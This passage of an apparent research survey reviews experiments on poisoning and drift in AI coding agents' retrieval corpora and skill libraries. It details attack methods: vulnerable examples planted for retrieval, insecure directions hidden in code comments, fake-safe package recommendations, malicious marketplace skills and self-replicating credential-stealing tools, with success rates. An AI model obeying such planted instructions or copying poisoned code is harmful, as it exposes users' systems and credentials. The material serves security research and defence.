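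The researchers tested four models on five tasks. For each task, they used the same twelve conversations in three different orders, which gave 60 libraries across all the models. The table shows the average share of unapproved instructions that each model carried out.

| Model | No learned skills | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 19.2% | 39.0% | 68.0% |
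| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 53.5% | 9.0% | 25.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.0% | 38.5% | 34.0% | 50.5% |
| Inkling-Small | 2.2% | 16.2% | 16.7% | 39.2% |

Every average increased, but some only slightly. GPT-OSS-120B's rose by 48.8 points with the first order and 4.3 with the second. Results for individual libraries varied even more. The agent became more likely to obey unapproved instructions with 43 of the 60 libraries, became less likely with 8, and did not change with 9. For one file-creation task, Qwen3.8-27B obeyed none of these instructions after learning from the conversations in one order, 62.5 per cent after another and 95 per cent after the third. Order may not fully explain this, because a language model doesn't write the same skills each time. Either way, two users with nearly the same history could end up with very different agents.

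Wang and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights instead of a library. Some models' average scores barely changed. Qwen3.8-27B's average rose by 0.7 points in one of its three runs, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.8.

The text of the skills explains much of the difference between libraries. In the library with the largest increase, one skill told the agent to turn the instructions in a file into a checklist and carry them out. The skill did not mention whether the user wanted this. Four of the 60 libraries contained a rule to ask the user first. With those four, the agent carried out none of the unapproved instructions and still completed at least 94.4 per cent of the approved ones.

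Examples mattered as well as rules. The skills in another library only covered how to format a reply, but their sample replies showed the agent following an instruction in a document to create a file. With that library, the agent followed 45 per cent of unapproved instructions.

A further experiment tested whether more varied experience would prevent the problem. With the original twelve conversations, Qwen3.8-27B obeyed 35.8 per cent of unapproved instructions in one task. Adding twelve ordinary requests to read a document barely changed the rate, which was 35.0 per cent. When the added documents contained an instruction and the user praised the agent for not following it, the rate fell to 5.8 per cent. The agent needed examples where obeying would have been wrong, and a store of successes may contain very few of them.

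The learning conversations were deliberately one-sided, and real users make more varied requests. The skills were instructions for a personal assistant, so the percentages don't carry over to a code corpus. But a code corpus can also lack examples of when not to reuse something.

### Rewriting the same code ten times

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) tested a loop that consisted almost entirely of repeated rewriting. The experiment started with ten pieces of C and Java code that reviewers and scanners had found to be secure. GPT-4o rewrote each piece ten times under each of four kinds of prompt, which asked for faster code, more features, better security or simply an improvement. Each rewrite started from the previous version, and the experiment produced 400 samples in total.

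The study's headline result is a 37.6 per cent increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The detailed results don't show how this was calculated, but the comparison is presumably with an early round, since the original code had no known vulnerabilities. The researchers report an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities of any severity per sample in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three.

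The number of vulnerabilities varied widely with the type of request. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities and requests for speed to 124, compared with 38 for requests about security. In one case, the model removed a data size check in the first round to make the code faster, and later rounds added more memory errors. In another, the model was given a vague request to improve a database function and removed its protection against hostile input while simplifying it.

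Even the security requests often made the code less secure after the first few rounds. By then the model had fixed the obvious problems, and it began adding extra layers of encryption and its own versions of standard security functions, which contained new mistakes. A developer with secure code would normally stop asking for changes, but the experiment required a rewrite every round.

Some of the increase comes from the code doing more, since vulnerabilities rose with complexity. GPT-4o is also an old model that writes less secure code than current ones. The experiment tested repeated rewriting without a corpus. It had no retrieval, no choice between old and new versions, and no check to reject a bad version. It most resembles a loop that overwrites its entries and stores whatever the generator returns.

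### Where the measurements stop

The experiments differ in what they carry forward, how many times they do so and what they use for comparison.

| Experiment | Material carried forward | Rounds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Skills written before the task | One | No skills |
| Lin and colleagues | Skills from a successful run | One | No skills |
| Orlanski and colleagues | The agent's whole program | Three to eight steps | Human projects |
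| Shao and colleagues, tools | A stored tool | One | None in the main results |
| Wang and colleagues | Skills from praised conversations | Twelve conversations | No learned skills |
| Shukla and colleagues | One piece of code | Ten | Secure starting code |

Orlanski and colleagues provide good evidence that agents' programs usually contain more duplicated code and become more complicated as the agents extend them. Wang and colleagues show that, for the models and tasks they tested, a small library built from approved work can weaken an agent's resistance to hidden instructions. Their comparison is the best controlled of the six because the agents differed only in what they had learned.

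The claim that a company's code corpus will become less secure over several years is an extrapolation. None of these experiments combines a growing collection of code, similarity search, an acceptance check and repeated measurements of security. The missing parts could speed up drift, if retrieval keeps returning the worst entries, or slow it down, if a strict check keeps them out. Companies also replace their generators, and a better model might add the path check to new download functions even when older examples omit it.

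A direct test would run the same generator on several thousand tasks, once with a growing corpus and once with a corpus frozen at the start, and compare the security of the new code at regular intervals. Xiong and colleagues' experiment with EHRAgent used most of this design, including the frozen memory, but it measured whether the answers were correct and didn't check the code for vulnerabilities.

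## How planted examples lead to vulnerable code

An attacker can use the same loop that causes drift on its own to get flawed code into a company's products. Suppose the attacker wants the invented company's next download page to have the path traversal hole. They write a download function without the path check, publish it where the company collects its examples, and wait. The poisoned entry only has to be in the prompt when a developer asks for a download page, whereas poisoned training data has to change the model.

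### Retrieval and copying

A poisoned entry does harm only if the system retrieves it for an ordinary request and the generator then reproduces its weakness. If the system retrieves the entry for a share $r$ of the requests the attacker is aiming at, and the copy rate is $c$, the attack succeeds for a share

$$r\times c$$

For example, if the system retrieves the entry for 90 per cent of download requests and the copy rate is 70 per cent, the attack succeeds 63 per cent of the time. Allowing for the baseline rate $b$, the increase in flawed code is

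$$r\,(c-b)$$

If 30 per cent of download functions have the hole without the poisoned entry, the increase is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 percentage points.

The poisoned entry can reach prompts even if it is a tiny part of the corpus, because the system picks entries by their similarity to the request. If the system retrieves five entries per request, the poisoned one appears whenever fewer than five others match more closely. With random selection from a corpus of 10,000 entries, it would appear in only one prompt in 2,000. Adding thousands of entries about unrelated tasks wouldn't push it out. The attacker can also aim at a task for which the corpus has few good examples.

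### One planted example among 12,053 functions

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, measured the effect with 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python. Each came from a real project and had two versions, one with a known vulnerability and one with it fixed. The fixed versions made up the clean corpus. The researchers then asked four models to write each function from a description, with one retrieved example in the prompt.

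In the easier version of the attack, the attacker knows what the developer will ask for. The researchers simulated this by adding the vulnerable function that best matched each request. The table shows the share of generated code that a judge rated vulnerable, with retrieval by embeddings (the JINA model) and by keywords (BM25).

| Model | Embeddings, clean corpus | Embeddings, one poisoned entry | Keywords, clean corpus | Keywords, one poisoned entry |
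|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 29% | 48% | 27% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 25% | 44% | 28% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama-3 | 18% | 34% | 22% | 28% |

In the study, a single poisoned example raised the share of CodeLlama's generated code that was vulnerable from 29 per cent with the clean corpus to 48 per cent, an increase of 19 points. The researchers chose a new poisoned example for every request, so the result doesn't mean that one planted function made half of 12,053 different programs vulnerable. An attacker targeting 50 different tasks would need about 50 entries.

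Even so, one entry in 12,054 put vulnerable code into 38 per cent of the prompts when the system used embeddings. With keyword search, only 5 per cent of prompts contained vulnerable code, which explains most of the difference between the two halves of the table. The rate was lower because keyword search was worse at finding relevant code. It ranked the right function first for 14 per cent of requests, compared with 79 per cent for embeddings. A company that improves its search will find better examples for its developers, but will also retrieve well-matched poisoned entries more often.

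Adding more poisoned entries for the same request helped the attacker only a little. With nine entries instead of one, CodeLlama's rate of vulnerable code rose from 48 to 53 per cent.

The attack is harder when the attacker doesn't know the requests and instead plants vulnerable examples of common kinds of function. With about 2,400 planted entries and embedding-based retrieval, 36 per cent of CodeLlama's output was vulnerable, 7 percentage points above the clean baseline. Reaching 47 per cent took about 9,600 entries. Poisoning on that scale would be hard to hide, so an attacker who knows roughly what a company is about to build has a large advantage. Lin and colleagues point out that outsiders can sometimes learn this from public project plans and code reviews.

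The rate of vulnerable code also varied with the type of flaw. When the retrieved example was vulnerable and the attacker knew the request, the four models wrote vulnerable code in 69 per cent of path traversal cases and 36 per cent of cases involving uploads of dangerous files.

### How far to trust the judge

Functions cut out of a project often don't compile on their own, so Lin and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to decide which ones were vulnerable. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand and agreed with 72 to 84 per cent of them, depending on the programming language. The researchers also tested the model on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. The published scores imply that it caught 72 to 80 per cent of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged roughly 12 to 19 per cent of the fixed ones.

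Much of the clean baseline may therefore be false alarms. The comparison still holds, because a judge that makes the same kinds of mistake with and without poison makes the two results look more alike than they are. If its error rates on generated code matched those on the test pairs, the true gap for CodeLlama would be closer to 30 points than 19. This correction is rough because the manual check covered only code from poisoned runs, and the judge may have behaved differently on the rest.

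The setup gave the attacker an important advantage. The planted example was the closest match from a large collection of vulnerable functions, which included the old, vulnerable version of the function the developer wanted. A real attacker would seldom have such a good match. However, the corpus also contained the fixed version of that function, so the poisoned entry had an unusually strong competitor.

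### Entries made for the task

In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) studied attackers who make a matching example instead of searching for one. They turned 85 secure Java and C functions into working but vulnerable versions presented as safe, covering ten types of weakness. Each version was aimed at one expected task, and only one was aimed at any given request. The vulnerable versions made up 0.7 per cent of the total when added to the same kind of corpus of 12,053 fixed functions.

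The system put three examples into each prompt, and all 85 poisoned entries appeared in the prompts for their corresponding requests. Gadey and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the poisoned entry was in the prompt and the new code contained the intended weakness. They then repeated the experiment with CodeGuarder, a defence that looks up security advice relevant to the task and adds it to the prompt.

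| Model | Successful attacks | With security guidance | Path traversal | Path traversal with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 (0.93) | 60 of 85 (0.71) | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 (0.80) | 51 of 85 (0.60) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (0.80) | 34 of 85 (0.40) | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The guidance hardly affected retrieval. With Code Llama, 84 of the 85 poisoned entries still reached the prompt. The guidance instead made the models less likely to copy the poisoned code, though the effect varied by model. Successful attacks on Qwen fell by half, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Code Llama still reproduced most of the weaknesses, even with advice against them in the same prompt. A general security reminder had similar limits in the earlier memory-safety experiment.

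In a control experiment, the researchers replaced each poisoned entry with a secure counterpart, and Code Llama still produced the target weakness in 25 of 85 cases (29 per cent). The poison therefore accounts for roughly 64 of the 93 percentage points. For path traversal it accounts for half, since five of ten functions had the weakness even with the secure example in the prompt. The published results don't include this control with the security guidance switched on, so some of the 40 to 71 per cent that remained might have occurred without any poison.

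False assurances of safety contributed very little to the attacks' success. Of the 85 attacks on Code Llama, 79 succeeded with the assurances and 77 without them. The generator mostly followed the code, so deleting suspicious comments from a corpus would offer little protection.

When Gadey and colleagues reworded all 85 requests, the system still retrieved every poisoned entry and 78 attacks succeeded, so the attacker doesn't need to guess the developer's exact words. The attacker still has to guess the task, because the system retrieved a poisoned entry for only eight of 50 requests that the entries weren't made for. The generated code was vulnerable in six of those eight cases, but some of the six may have been ordinary mistakes, since Code Llama often made the same mistakes with a clean corpus.

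The judge was again a language model, GLM-5.1, which checked whether the main piece of code in each answer did the requested job and contained the intended weakness, following separate rules for each type. A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, also judged Qwen's answers. It rated all 85 as vulnerable without the guidance, 17 more than GLM-5.1 did. With the guidance, the two judges' success rates were 61 and 40 per cent. Gadey and colleagues cautiously used the lower figures, but a disagreement of about 20 points is large. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 may also be too quick to label code vulnerable, given that it flagged every answer without the guidance.

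Retrieval was nearly perfect in large part because each test request described the job that one of the poisoned entries did, and nobody inspected the entries before they went into the corpus. Gadey and colleagues compare their attack with the earlier one on four types of weakness and report an average success rate of 0.97, against 0.67 for Lin and colleagues. The two studies used different requests and judges, so this isn't a fair measure of how much better the newer method is. Still, an example made for a task probably works better than one borrowed from another project.

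Neither study ran the generated code through an acceptance check. Lin and colleagues compared the code with the correct solutions and found that poisoning barely changed the similarity. For CodeLlama with embeddings, it fell from 0.77 to 0.75. This suggests that many of the vulnerable functions would have passed ordinary functional tests, although similar code doesn't always work.

### Steering the choice of packages

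An attacker can also put the harm in a package that the generated code imports, leaving the code itself free of vulnerabilities. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) planted documentation altered to recommend packages the attacker chose. They counted how often the generated program imported the recommended package, which is easy to check without a judge.

Results varied by model and by package. For a package posing as a safer version of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, GPT-4o-mini followed the recommendation 68 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 10 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 26 per cent of the time, but followed a recommendation for a false package in the language Rust 96 per cent of the time. Names that looked like spelling mistakes generally worked less often than names that suggested a newer or safer version, probably because the models corrected the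 spelling. With DeepSeek-V3, the attack on matplotlib began to work when poisoned documents made up about 3 per cent of those that mentioned the library, or 0.01 per cent of the whole collection.

These programs would be hard to catch by scanning their code. In the three cases Ye and colleagues tested, code written from poisoned documentation did not have significantly more security problems than code written from clean documentation. The attack also requires that the attacker has published the package and that the developer installs it, though it is unfamiliar, without looking it up. The invented React tool that Eriksen traced shows that it is plausible for a developer to do this.

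### Newer models

Lin and colleagues and Gadey and colleagues tested five models between them. GPT-4o was among the best available in 2024 but is now far behind, and the only recent model, Qwen 3.5 9B, is small enough that the researchers ran it on a laptop. The exact success rates are therefore a poor guide to what a current leading model would do.

The memory-safety experiment is better evidence that current models still copy mistakes. But it involved old mistakes in familiar projects, with no attacker and no similarity search, so it is evidence only for the copying step of the attack.

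Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, tested somewhat newer agents by hiding harmful actions, such as stealing passwords or redirecting software downloads, in the code examples of 1,070 skills. They assumed that the agent had already loaded the skill, so they also did not test retrieval. Across eight combinations of model and agent software, the agents reproduced or ran the harmful part in 11.6 to 33.5 per cent of attempts.

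The lowest figure, for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, is misleading because 61 per cent of attempts ended in technical errors that counted as failed attacks. Among the attempts that finished, the agent reproduced or ran the harmful part in about 30 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had few errors in Anthropic's Claude Code, where it reproduced or ran the harmful part in 13.5 per cent of attempts and ran it in 2.3 per cent. In OpenHands, an open-source agent with fewer built-in protections, Sonnet ran it in 10.7 per cent.

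Claude Sonnet 4.6 also served as the judge, but its ratings agreed closely with those of two security experts who reviewed a tenth of the cases. Qu and colleagues reported four security problems to the companies and projects behind the agents. Those companies and projects confirmed all four and fixed two.

The agents refused most of these skills, probably because code that sends passwords to a stranger looks like an attack. A download function without a path check looks normal, so training a model to refuse malicious requests may give little protection against a poisoned entry whose only fault is a missing line. The low rates for Sonnet therefore aren't a reliable forecast for that kind of entry.

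Entries can also contain instructions. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) put insecure directions into code comments and asked ten small open models to complete the code. Between 77.4 and 92.3 per cent of the completions were vulnerable, compared with 1.7 to 5.1 per cent on ordinary tasks. The ordinary tasks were different, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it because the gap is so large. Munir and colleagues didn't measure closed models. In their sample attack, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request for the insecure code but wrote it when the same request appeared as a programmer's note.

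### Ways into a real collection

All of these experiments start with the poisoned examples already in place. In practice, an attacker has to get them there, and the most obvious way is through public code, because companies and researchers often build a corpus from public repositories and anyone can create a repository. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes a campaign with about 7,600 malicious repositories on GitHub. More than 800 of them posed as skills or as MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data. Public directories of such tools listed these repositories more than 600 times.

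Island, which sells a secure web browser to companies, asked Claude Code to find a skill for writing film prompts. In one run, the agent recommended a legitimate skill but also offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated its installation instructions. In other runs, it recognised the danger. The malicious repositories contained password-stealing malware rather than vulnerable example code, but the test shows that agents can find an attacker's material without anyone sending them a link.

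Skill marketplaces give attackers a more direct route, because people go there to install skills for their agents. Several groups have searched these marketplaces for malicious skills. In *Technical Report*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) did so for the security company Snyk. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran suspicious skills in isolated test environments and then reviewed those that misbehaved. *MalSkills* (2026) presents a scanner and reports its manually reviewed findings from seven marketplaces.

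| Audit | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |

These are minimum counts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged, and none of the three audits could confirm a malicious skill that its scanner had missed. The counts also shouldn't be added together, because the marketplaces overlap. The first audit found a higher share partly because its sample came mainly from ClawHub, a marketplace for the personal agent OpenClaw. ClawHub also supplied 230 of the 400 malicious skills in the largest audit.

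A few attackers account for many of the cases. Liu and colleagues traced 54.1 per cent of their cases to one person or group, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) attributes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub to a few large campaigns. Marketplaces' own checks miss some malicious skills. *MalSkills* reports 262 in three marketplaces that already scanned their skills or said they did.

Much higher figures also circulate, but they count scanner warnings. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills and reported that marketplace scanners flag between 3.8 and 41.9 per cent of skills. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners had all examined, all five flagged only 33. When Holzbauer and colleagues checked 2,887 flagged cases alongside the projects they came from, only 15 (0.52 per cent) still seemed suspicious. That figure is probably too low for the marketplaces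 as a whole, because the method couldn't include ClawHub and a careful attacker could build a respectable-looking project around a bad skill.

The bigger problem for the invented company is that the audits were looking for other kinds of attack. Almost 90 per cent of the malicious skills in *MalSkills* stole data, and Liu and colleagues deliberately left out vulnerabilities that looked like carelessness, as a planted download function without a path check would. The audits are good evidence that attackers can get material into these collections, but they don't measure how often anyone has planted vulnerable code for generators to copy.

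An attacker may be able to take over an existing skill instead of publishing a new one. Some marketplaces only link to a project on GitHub. If the project's owner changes their username, someone else can sometimes register the old name and replace the contents. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed this way through seven abandoned repositories. Most had few users, but one had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the old names so nobody else could take them.

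The last way to plant an example is through someone who already has access, such as an employee, a contractor or an outsider using a stolen account. None of the marketplace audits would detect this. These people can add a function directly to the company's own project and are likely to know which features the company plans to build next. Their circumstances resemble the easier version of Lin and colleagues' attack, in which a single well-matched entry was often enough.

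The marketplaces took down all 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported, but that doesn't delete copies people had already installed. It also doesn't delete any new entries an agent wrote from those copies, a possibility that Wu and colleagues study.

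## Poison that the generator stores again itself

An agent that reads a poisoned skill may write and store its own version before the marketplace removes the original. Wu and colleagues call this self-poisoning. It happens on the CREATE-path, where the generator imitates an entry instead of calling it, so the agent never has to run the attacker's code.

Suppose an attacker gets a download function into the invented company's corpus that works properly but also sends the server's passwords to an outside address. A developer asks for a way to download invoices, and the system puts the attacker's function into the prompt as an example. The generator writes an invoice function in the same style and includes the lines that send the passwords. The agent runs the new function to test it, and the passwords leave the server for the first time. The function delivers the invoice, so the system stores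 it under a name the generator chose. When someone later asks for contract downloads, the system can retrieve the invoice function and the generator can copy the harmful lines again.

If the company then finds and deletes the attacker's function, the invoice function stays in the corpus. Searching for code that calls the deleted function won't help, because nothing ever called it.

### The EVOMAL experiment

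Wu and colleagues measured how often this happens, using an attack called EVOMAL. Their agent had a library of 232 ordinary helper functions for software engineering and eight planted ones. The tasks were 153 real problem reports from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the system retrieved the five entries whose descriptions were closest to the task, and the agent wrote a new tool. The researchers tested six models from six companies, ranging in size from Devstral-Small-2 (22 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4-Pro (about 1.6 trillion).

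Each planted function did a useful job, such as running a project's tests, but also contained code that collected passwords and access keys. The credentials were fake, and the code could only send them to a server on the same machine. A wrapper around the harmful part made it look like standard code that every tool should include. The researchers counted a task as self-poisoned if the agent stored a new tool that reproduced the wrapper. These tools nearly always included the harmful part too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote 64 such tools, and in 62 tasks the harmful code ran and contacted the server.

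The self-poisoning rate is the product of two other rates:

$$P(\text{self-poisoned})=P(\text{planted entry in prompt})\times P(\text{copied}\mid\text{planted entry in prompt})$$

The system put at least one planted entry into the prompt for 78.4 per cent of tasks. This share was the same for every model, because retrieval doesn't depend on which model writes the code. The copy rate ranged from 25.9 to 53.3 per cent. Multiplying it by the 78.4 per cent share gives self-poisoning rates of 20.3 to 41.8 per cent. In the control, the planted functions had neither the wrapper nor the harmful code.

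| Model | Copy rate | Self-poisoning rate | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.3% | 41.8% | 13.7% |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 47.6% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 46.7% | 36.6% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30.0% | 23.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.9% | 20.3% | 0.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 25.9% | 20.3% | 2.0% |

Each model wrote 31 to 64 poisoned tools, which raised the number of malicious entries from the eight planted to between 39 and 72. Model size did not predict the risk well. The smallest model copied the poison nearly as often as the largest, and two models with more than 100 billion parameters copied it least.

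The researchers also gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro planted entries that had the harmful code but no wrapper. It still poisoned itself in 11.1 per cent of tasks, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that ordinary imitation is enough to cause self-poisoning. The control gives this some support. The model copied from the harmless helpers in 13.7 per cent of tasks, so it seems to copy about this much from whatever it reads. But 11.1 per cent is only 17 tasks, all from one model. It also isn't clear how the researchers identified copies without the wrapper, which their usual test looks for. If the test they used here sometimes mistook the agent's own code for a copy, some of the 17 could be false positives.

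The choice of tasks helped the attack. Wu and colleagues used a keyword filter to select tasks that mentioned jobs the planted functions did, such as testing and reading source code. Over all 500 tasks in the benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's self-poisoning rate was 25.8 per cent. Planted entries still reached 66.8 per cent of the prompts, but the copy rate fell to 38.6 per cent because the model was less likely to copy a helper that had little to do with the task. Even within the 153 selected tasks, the self-poisoning rate varied widely between projects. It was 84 per cent for pytest, a testing tool, and zero for SymPy, a mathematics library.

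An attacker who knows what tasks to expect can succeed more often. When the researchers rewrote the planted descriptions to suit one family of tasks, the rates for the six models rose by 11.8 to 26.9 percentage points. The highest published rate, 86.7 per cent, comes from Qwen3-Coder-Next on only 15 tasks about pytest, and its control rate on those tasks was already 46.7 per cent. Even with one planted function instead of eight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro poisoned itself in 19.6 per cent of the original 153 tasks.

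### After the planted entries were gone

In these tests, the library stayed the same from task to task, so every poisoned tool was a direct copy of something the attacker had written. Wu and colleagues then ran several rounds in which the agent's tools were added to the library. In each round, the agent worked through all 153 tasks, and the researchers then replaced a random half of the library's non-planted entries with the agent's new tools. In one version, the planted entries stayed throughout. In the other, the researchers removed them after the first round and ran five more rounds.

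With the planted entries in the library, Qwen3-Coder-Next's self-poisoning rate rose from 34.6 to 66.7 per cent. Without them, it rose to 68 per cent, even though the only poisoned examples left were ones the model had written.

Gemma-4-31B's rate also rose after the removal, by about five points to 29.4 per cent, and Devstral-Small-2's held roughly steady. Wu and colleagues therefore conclude that three of the six models stayed infected. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7 fell almost to zero. GPT-OSS-120B is a borderline case because its rate fell slowly and was still half its starting level after five rounds.

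DeepSeek-V4-Pro had copied most often in the original test, yet it was one of the two models that recovered at once, because its tools were too specific to their original tasks to match other tasks. Over the five rounds after the removal, the agent attempted 765 tasks, and the system never retrieved one of its poisoned tools. MiniMax-M2.7 had the same result. Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B wrote more general helpers, which kept matching unrelated tasks.

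The four models whose own poisoned tools came up again copied them at least as often as they copied the attacker's. Qwen3-Coder-Next's copy rate was 63 per cent for its own poisoned tools and 44 per cent for the planted ones. The poison evidently didn't become less likely to be copied as it moved further from the original, at least over five rounds.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an infection by its reproduction number, the average number of people that one patient infects. Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to a library. Suppose the system retrieves a poisoned entry for $q$ tasks in the next round, on average. If the copy rate is $c$, the generator writes $cq$ new poisoned entries from it. Only a share $\phi$ of new entries get a place in the next library, so the reproduction number is

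$$\rho=c\,q\,\phi$$

If each entry lasts for one round, $Z_0$ poisoned entries become an average of $Z_0\rho^t$ after $t$ rounds.

For example, suppose the system retrieves each poisoned entry for six tasks, the generator copies it half the time, and half the new entries survive. The reproduction number is 0.5 × 6 × 0.5 = 1.5, so eight poisoned entries become 12 after one round, 18 after two and about 61 after five. If the system retrieves each entry for only two tasks, with the same copying and survival rates, the reproduction number is 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The eight entries then become four after one round, two after two and an average of 0.25 after five.

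An infection with a reproduction number above 1 can still die out by chance. Suppose each poisoned entry has an even chance of leaving no copies or three, which again averages 1.5. The chance $s$ that all descendants of one entry eventually disappear satisfies

$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}s^3$$

because either the entry leaves no copies or all three of its copies must die out too. The relevant solution is about 0.62. A single planted entry would therefore probably fail to establish itself, but with eight the chance that every line dies out is 0.62 to the power of eight, or about 2 per cent. An attacker gains a lot from planting a handful.

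Wu and colleagues estimated the three factors for each model from the initial round. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the copy rate was 0.442, each poisoned tool matched 18.25 tasks on average, and 91 per cent of new tools entered the library. Multiplying these gives a predicted number of 7.3. The table compares the predictions with the change in each model's self-poisoning rate after the removal.

| Model | Predicted reproduction number | Observed growth per round | Final rate as a multiple of the starting rate |
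|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7.33 | 1.15 | 1.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.44 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 6.55 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.51 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

All six predictions are above 1, but the infection clearly declined in three models. The observed figure measures the share of tasks that end in self-poisoning, which can't exceed 100 per cent, so the difference in scale between the two columns is less of a problem than it looks. Starting from 34.6 per cent, Qwen3-Coder-Next's rate could have grown by an average factor of at most about 1.24 per round. The formula also ignores poisoned entries that remain in the library from earlier rounds. About half of them remained, so this omission should, if anything, have made its predictions too low.

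The formula failed more seriously for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where it got the direction wrong. To estimate $q$, the researchers had added each poisoned tool on its own to the original library and counted how many of the 153 tasks retrieved it, which averaged 12.3. In the changing library, where the poisoned tools had to compete with everything else the model had written, the count was zero. Wu and colleagues think that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's harmless tools may have crowded out its poisoned ones, but they leave a direct test to future work. With the true value of $q$, the formula gives zero and correctly predicts a collapse, but nobody knew that value until the experiment had run.

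### How much the experiment favoured the attack

The researchers told the agent to write a reusable tool for every task, and the agent could read retrieved entries but not call them. Both conditions encourage copying. An agent in normal use can often call an existing function, or fix a bug without adding anything to a library. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written a new entry for only one task in ten and copied at the same rate when it did, its self-poisoning rate would have been about 4 per cent instead of 42. The poison would also have spread more slowly from round to round.

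The loop had no acceptance check, so any tool the agent wrote could enter the library. Turnover was also fast, with half of the library changing each round. With the planted entries still in place, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate never rose above its starting level when a quarter of the library changed each round, but it reached 60.1 per cent and was still rising when three-quarters changed. Every round also used the same 153 tasks, so a poisoned tool could match the task that had produced it.

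A company's corpus is usually much larger than 240 entries. When the researchers cut the number of ordinary entries from 232 to 64, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's self-poisoning rate rose from 41.8 to 60.1 per cent, so a larger corpus should offer some protection. It may not offer much against a well-matched entry, because similarity search can find one even among thousands.

The multi-round results also come from only one run per model. Chance plays a large part in a loop like this. In the experiment with invented facts, runs that started with the same store ended in opposite states. A second run might change the result for Devstral-Small-2 or GPT-OSS-120B, but probably not for Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose rate nearly doubled.

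The results don't seem to be specific to one piece of software. The attack succeeded at similar rates when DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran inside the coding agents OpenHands and Claude Code, and when the agent wrote its tools in Bash or JavaScript instead of Python. But the six models don't include the leading commercial ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the agents in these tests had no special defences. In separate tests, Wu and colleagues tried detectors and a warning in the prompt. They also proposed a quarantine for new entries.

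The attack may also be easier to resist than an ordinary vulnerability. It needed the agent to copy unfamiliar code that had nothing to do with the task, and most of its success depended on the wrapper. A download function that lacks a path check needs no wrapper, because the rest of the code is worth copying. In the memory-safety experiment, current agents often repeated such omissions. Wu and colleagues didn't run their multi-round test with this kind of flaw, so the flaw's reproduction number is unknown.

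### Poisoning the experience behind a skill

EVOMAL's attacker has to get an entry into the library. Some agents also write skills from records of their past work. An attacker who can influence those records doesn't need access to the library, because the agent turns a poisoned record into a skill as it would any other record.

In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on SkillClaw, which collects records from many users and shares the resulting skills among them. They put three poisoned records into each batch of 30. The records made an unwanted action, such as switching off security checks, look like a normal part of completing the task. SkillClaw wrote the action into a skill in 546 of 600 trials, or 91.0 per cent. Trace2Skill, which analyses each record separately before combining the lessons, did so in 369 of 600, or 61.5 per cent. A single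 poisoned record was much less effective, because both systems look for recurring patterns.

These figures cover only the writing of the skill. The researchers didn't test whether an agent using the skill would carry out the unwanted action, and they had switched off two optional quality checks in SkillClaw.

Turning a record into a skill can also make the poison harder to detect. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJack*, gave 65 poisoned records to a system called SkillX. A language model acting as a detector flagged 98.5 per cent of the records as malicious but only 11.4 per cent of the skills that SkillX wrote from them. Some of this drop may be because SkillX wrote 264 skills, about four for each record. If the harmful action ended up in only one of the four, the other three would have been harmless. Deleting the original records had limited effect, as 80.0 per cent of the attacks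 still worked afterwards in a test on matched tasks. Ying and colleagues counted an attack as working if the system selected a skill that their detectors flagged, so this figure measures what the system retrieved, not the damage done.

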